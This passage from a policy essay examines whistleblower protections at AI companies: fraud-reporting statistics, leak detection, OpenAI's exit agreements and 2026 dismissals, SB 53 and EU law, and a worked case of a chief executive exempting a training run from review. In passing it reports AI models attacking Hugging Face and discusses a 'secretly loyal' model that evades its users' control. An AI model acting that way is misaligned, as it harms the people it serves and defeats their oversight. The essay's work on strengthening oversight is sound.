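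State governments are harder for a president to control, and California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 without federal approval. But a state that depends on an industry's taxes may be cautious about driving it away. Congress has tried several times to override state AI laws and could try again. The European Commission has less reason to protect an American executive, but US officials would probably object to giving a foreign authority access to the most sensitive logs.

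Separating the right to inspect from the right to use the models would reduce the danger of abuse more than any choice of which public bodies get access. An inspector looking for misconduct needs to read records of access, exemptions and training jobs, but rarely needs a copy of the weights or an unrestricted account. If four public bodies can each read the records but none can run the model, a corrupt official in one of them can leak secrets or stay silent, but can't take over the model. The military and intelligence agencies would still obtain models under their own contracts, so inspectors would need to read the records of that use too.

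## Whistleblower protections

Employees often tell inspectors, auditors and directors where to look. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant after a tip, and much of the evidence that OpenAI's directors had against Sam Altman in 2023 came from one of his own executives. An outsider who can read every log at an AI company may still need an engineer to explain that a job labelled as routine maintenance was something else. An engineer who talks risks losing their job and sometimes a fortune in shares.

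### How often employees expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

In 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was identified, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

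Rewards seem to encourage people to come forward anyway. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health-care frauds often cheat government programmes, and the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

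The ACFE's surveys cover smaller and more varied frauds. In the 2024 edition, tips uncovered 43% of cases, about three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 52% of the tips, so they exposed about 22% of all cases. That is close to Dyck and colleagues' figure, although the two samples are very different.

Both figures may understate how much a check on AI leaders would depend on staff, because no customer or lender would lose money if a chief executive privately used a helpful-only model.

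### Why leak detection catches people who report

An engineer who wants to prove that the chief executive exempted a training run from review will probably need a copy of the exemption. The engineer therefore opens a file unrelated to their current task, saves it and sends it to someone outside the company. A spy would take the same steps, so monitoring that works properly flags both. An analyst then passes the engineer's case up to managers who report to the chief executive.

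Other insider-threat controls also make whistleblowing harder, even when leadership doesn't intend them to. Least privilege and compartments reduce the number of people who can see the evidence. Logs of who opened a document make it easy to work out who reported it. An engineer who knows that the company reads these logs may decide not to look, even if no alert ever fires.

A company can't solve the problem by being lenient about leaks. Foreign intelligence services want model weights, and a spy could claim to be worried about safety. An honest employee who sends a safety document to a friend might reveal a weakness that attackers could use. If a good motive excused any disclosure, the company couldn't effectively enforce a rule against leaks, because investigators can't observe motives.

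Insider-threat controls can record where a document went, and American law already distinguishes between disclosures partly by who receives them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But the immunity requires a suspected violation and covers only liability for the disclosure itself, so the company might still dismiss the person.

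An AI company could go further by letting staff send any document to a designated outside recipient, such as a law firm that works only for the independent directors. Leadership would have no access to records of these submissions. If an alert concerned someone who had recently reported an executive, the law firm would decide whether to proceed with the investigation. Spies would gain little from this channel because the recipients would be bound to keep everything secret.

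### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing.

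After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised. He said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws, which cover illegal acts, were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.

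### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, reported that the company's internal investigation had found that they went "outside established company procedures". OpenAI said that its safety teams see information that requires deep trust, and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

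OpenAI suspected three safety researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

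The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a letter they sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups giving their side. Korbak had been a contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR but gave no details. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

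Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to a commentary in Fortune, he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported it within minutes. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says all three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

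*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. The commentary is advocacy by people who help AI whistleblowers speak out. Their criticism is fair if Korbak's account is complete, but a company can welcome an evaluator and still object to what one employee told the evaluator.

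The published evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. Disappearing messages would help someone leak secrets, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and any messages that might have cleared the researchers would also be deleted. OpenAI had found the hidden recorder in its executive conference room about a day earlier, which gave it a new reason to worry about insiders. No published account links the researchers to the recorder.

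The accounts also don't describe any of the three as having reported an executive's misconduct before losing their jobs, so the case isn't a clear example of retaliation. It does show why it matters who interprets the rules. Korbak's job required him to talk to outsiders, and OpenAI decided afterwards which conversations had gone too far. Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know which conversations those were may stop talking to evaluators altogether.

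The company had fired people over suspected leaks before, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. According to Riley, Aschenbrenner has said he showed a safety document to researchers outside the company before he was fired.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Such a broad promise would be hard to keep because safety information can include details of an unpatched weakness. A committee of independent directors could instead review each dismissal of safety staff and publish its conclusion without revealing secrets.

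### The law in California, Washington and Europe

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also protects some AI staff who report dangers. In the EU, a 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and each member state applies it through its own law.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first. The Republican Chuck Grassley introduced it with senators from both parties, but a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 had recorded no step beyond its referral to a committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Lawmakers were still fighting over other parts of that bill on 12 November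 (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), and a proposed amendment may never reach the final text.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants |
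| Which dangers count | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency law | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose |
| Who may be told | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act | The company or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances |
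| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees, in addition to remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

**Who is covered.** SB 53 gives its special protections to far fewer people than the other two. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the bill's amendments, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who keeps the training cluster running may see an executive's order before any safety specialist does, but may not qualify for the protections, which cover employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical incidents. Such employees can still use section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, an older law that protects reports of suspected illegality.

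California sets a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

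These categories fit a terrorist or a runaway model better than a rogue chief executive. If an executive personally directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, a company lawyer could argue that the model had human oversight and never escaped anyone's control. The employee's lawyer could answer that a secretly loyal model evades the control of its ordinary users. No published ruling seems to have settled the question. The federal bill avoids this problem because it covers danger to public safety, public health or national security without specifying how the model causes it.

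Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a report to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee who told METR about an executive's exemption would have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even if METR understood the evidence much better. The government could fix this by designating approved evaluators as recipients of protected reports. European law allows public disclosure if authorities haven't acted in time, if the public faces imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work. The European AI Office has offered an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

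Under SB 53, an employee must show that their whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees a good deal, because employers rarely put a retaliatory motive in writing. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell which account is true.

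But leak detection can give the company a defence. People who gather evidence often break a rule on handling documents, and a company with thorough logs can prove it. A court would then have to decide whether the company normally dismisses people for such a breach. SB 53 lets judges order temporary relief while a case continues and requires them to consider the chilling effect on other staff. The federal bill would let an employee sue before a jury if the Labor Department hadn't decided the complaint within 180 days. It would also ban contracts that waive these rights or require arbitration first. Neither provides rewards, although the health-care figures suggest that rewards would bring more people forward.

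### The engineer and the unexplained training run

Suppose the chief executive of a large California AI company tells an engineer to exempt a training run from review, saying only that it is confidential. The engineer doesn't know what data the run uses or what the resulting model is for, and no law forbids training a model without an internal review.

To use SB 53's first ground, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the run created a specific and substantial danger on a catastrophic scale. An unexplained run is suspicious, but the engineer can't say what the danger is, and the claim becomes weaker the less the chief executive explains.

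The second ground looks more promising. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that violates its framework also violates state law. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. If the framework promises an independent review of every training run, the engineer can reasonably believe the exemption violates the law. An engineer who doesn't qualify for SB 53's special protections can make the same report under section 1102.5, which also protects people who refuse to take part in illegal acts.

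If the framework describes review only in general terms, or lets leadership grant exceptions, the order may comply with it. The engineer would then have no clear protection in California for reporting the order, and the company could probably dismiss them for refusing it. Leaders who draft a vague framework therefore weaken both their own obligations and their employees' protection.

The federal bill would help more, if Congress passed it. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the engineer would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. A reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger would be enough, though the engineer would still have trouble meeting the "specific" requirement. The bill's definition of a security vulnerability might fit the case better. If skipping the review also left the new weights outside the company's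 access controls, the engineer could report a lapse that might allow somebody to take them.

Protection under European law would depend on where the engineer works and whether the model reaches the market. A colleague in Dublin with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act could report it without proof. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the company could argue that the Act did not cover the run. An engineer employed in San Francisco might also have trouble using a European country's employment law against an American employer.

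An engineer who reports a suspicious order from the chief executive is safest when the company has already publicly promised not to do what the executive ordered. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty about which reports are protected by protecting any good-faith report that someone has exempted a training run, a model's weights or an executive's account from the usual controls. The engineer would need to prove only that the exemption existed, and whoever received the report could find out what it was for.

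### Complaints that end with the accused

Many employees will raise a concern inside the company first, which is often sensible because a colleague can quickly clear up a misunderstanding. SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from covered employees and to give each person who files one a monthly update. The company must share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

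This exception matters for complaints about a chief executive, but it has gaps. It doesn't forbid the company from showing the report to the accused executive, and it applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing by that person. If the engineer writes that "somebody" exempted a run, the chief executive receives the report with the others. The staff who handle reports may also work for the chief executive and mention a report informally. Anonymity gives little protection if the chief executive gave the order to only one engineer. A quarterly report to directors may arrive long after the run has finished.

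The companies' own channels for raising concerns have similar weaknesses. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't guarantee that a complaint about the chief executive will reach a director. At OpenAI, the executives who heard warnings about poor monitoring also wanted the tests finished quickly.

Accounting law offers a better model. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committees of listed American companies have had to give employees a way to complain anonymously about accounting. An AI company's independent directors could do the same for complaints about access to models, and have an outside firm read each one the day it arrives. The directors could then preserve the access logs before asking the chief executive for an explanation. At Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can replace the directors, an employee would have more reason to go straight to the attorney general.

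### Reports need witnesses

Legal protection can make witnesses more willing to speak, but it can't create them. Let *w* be the number of people who see enough to become suspicious, and *r* the chance that each reports it to someone who can act. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *r*)ʷ

If five witnesses each had a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 23%. If better protection raised each witness's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 67%. Under that same protection, it would be only 20% with one witness and zero with none. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the protections could lose much of their value as AI systems replace potential witnesses.

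People who see only a small part of a project may not realise they are witnessing misconduct. The engineer who exempts the training run knows about the order to do so, a colleague may know about the data, and a third person may know where the finished weights went. Each part could look harmless alone, but someone who received all three reports could put them together. This is a reason to encourage staff to report odd exemptions even when nobody suspects a crime.

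Companies can also make sure there are witnesses. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights may not stop a chief executive if both approvers defer, but at least two people will know about the order. Companies could keep such rules for the most sensitive actions even after AI systems can do the work alone.
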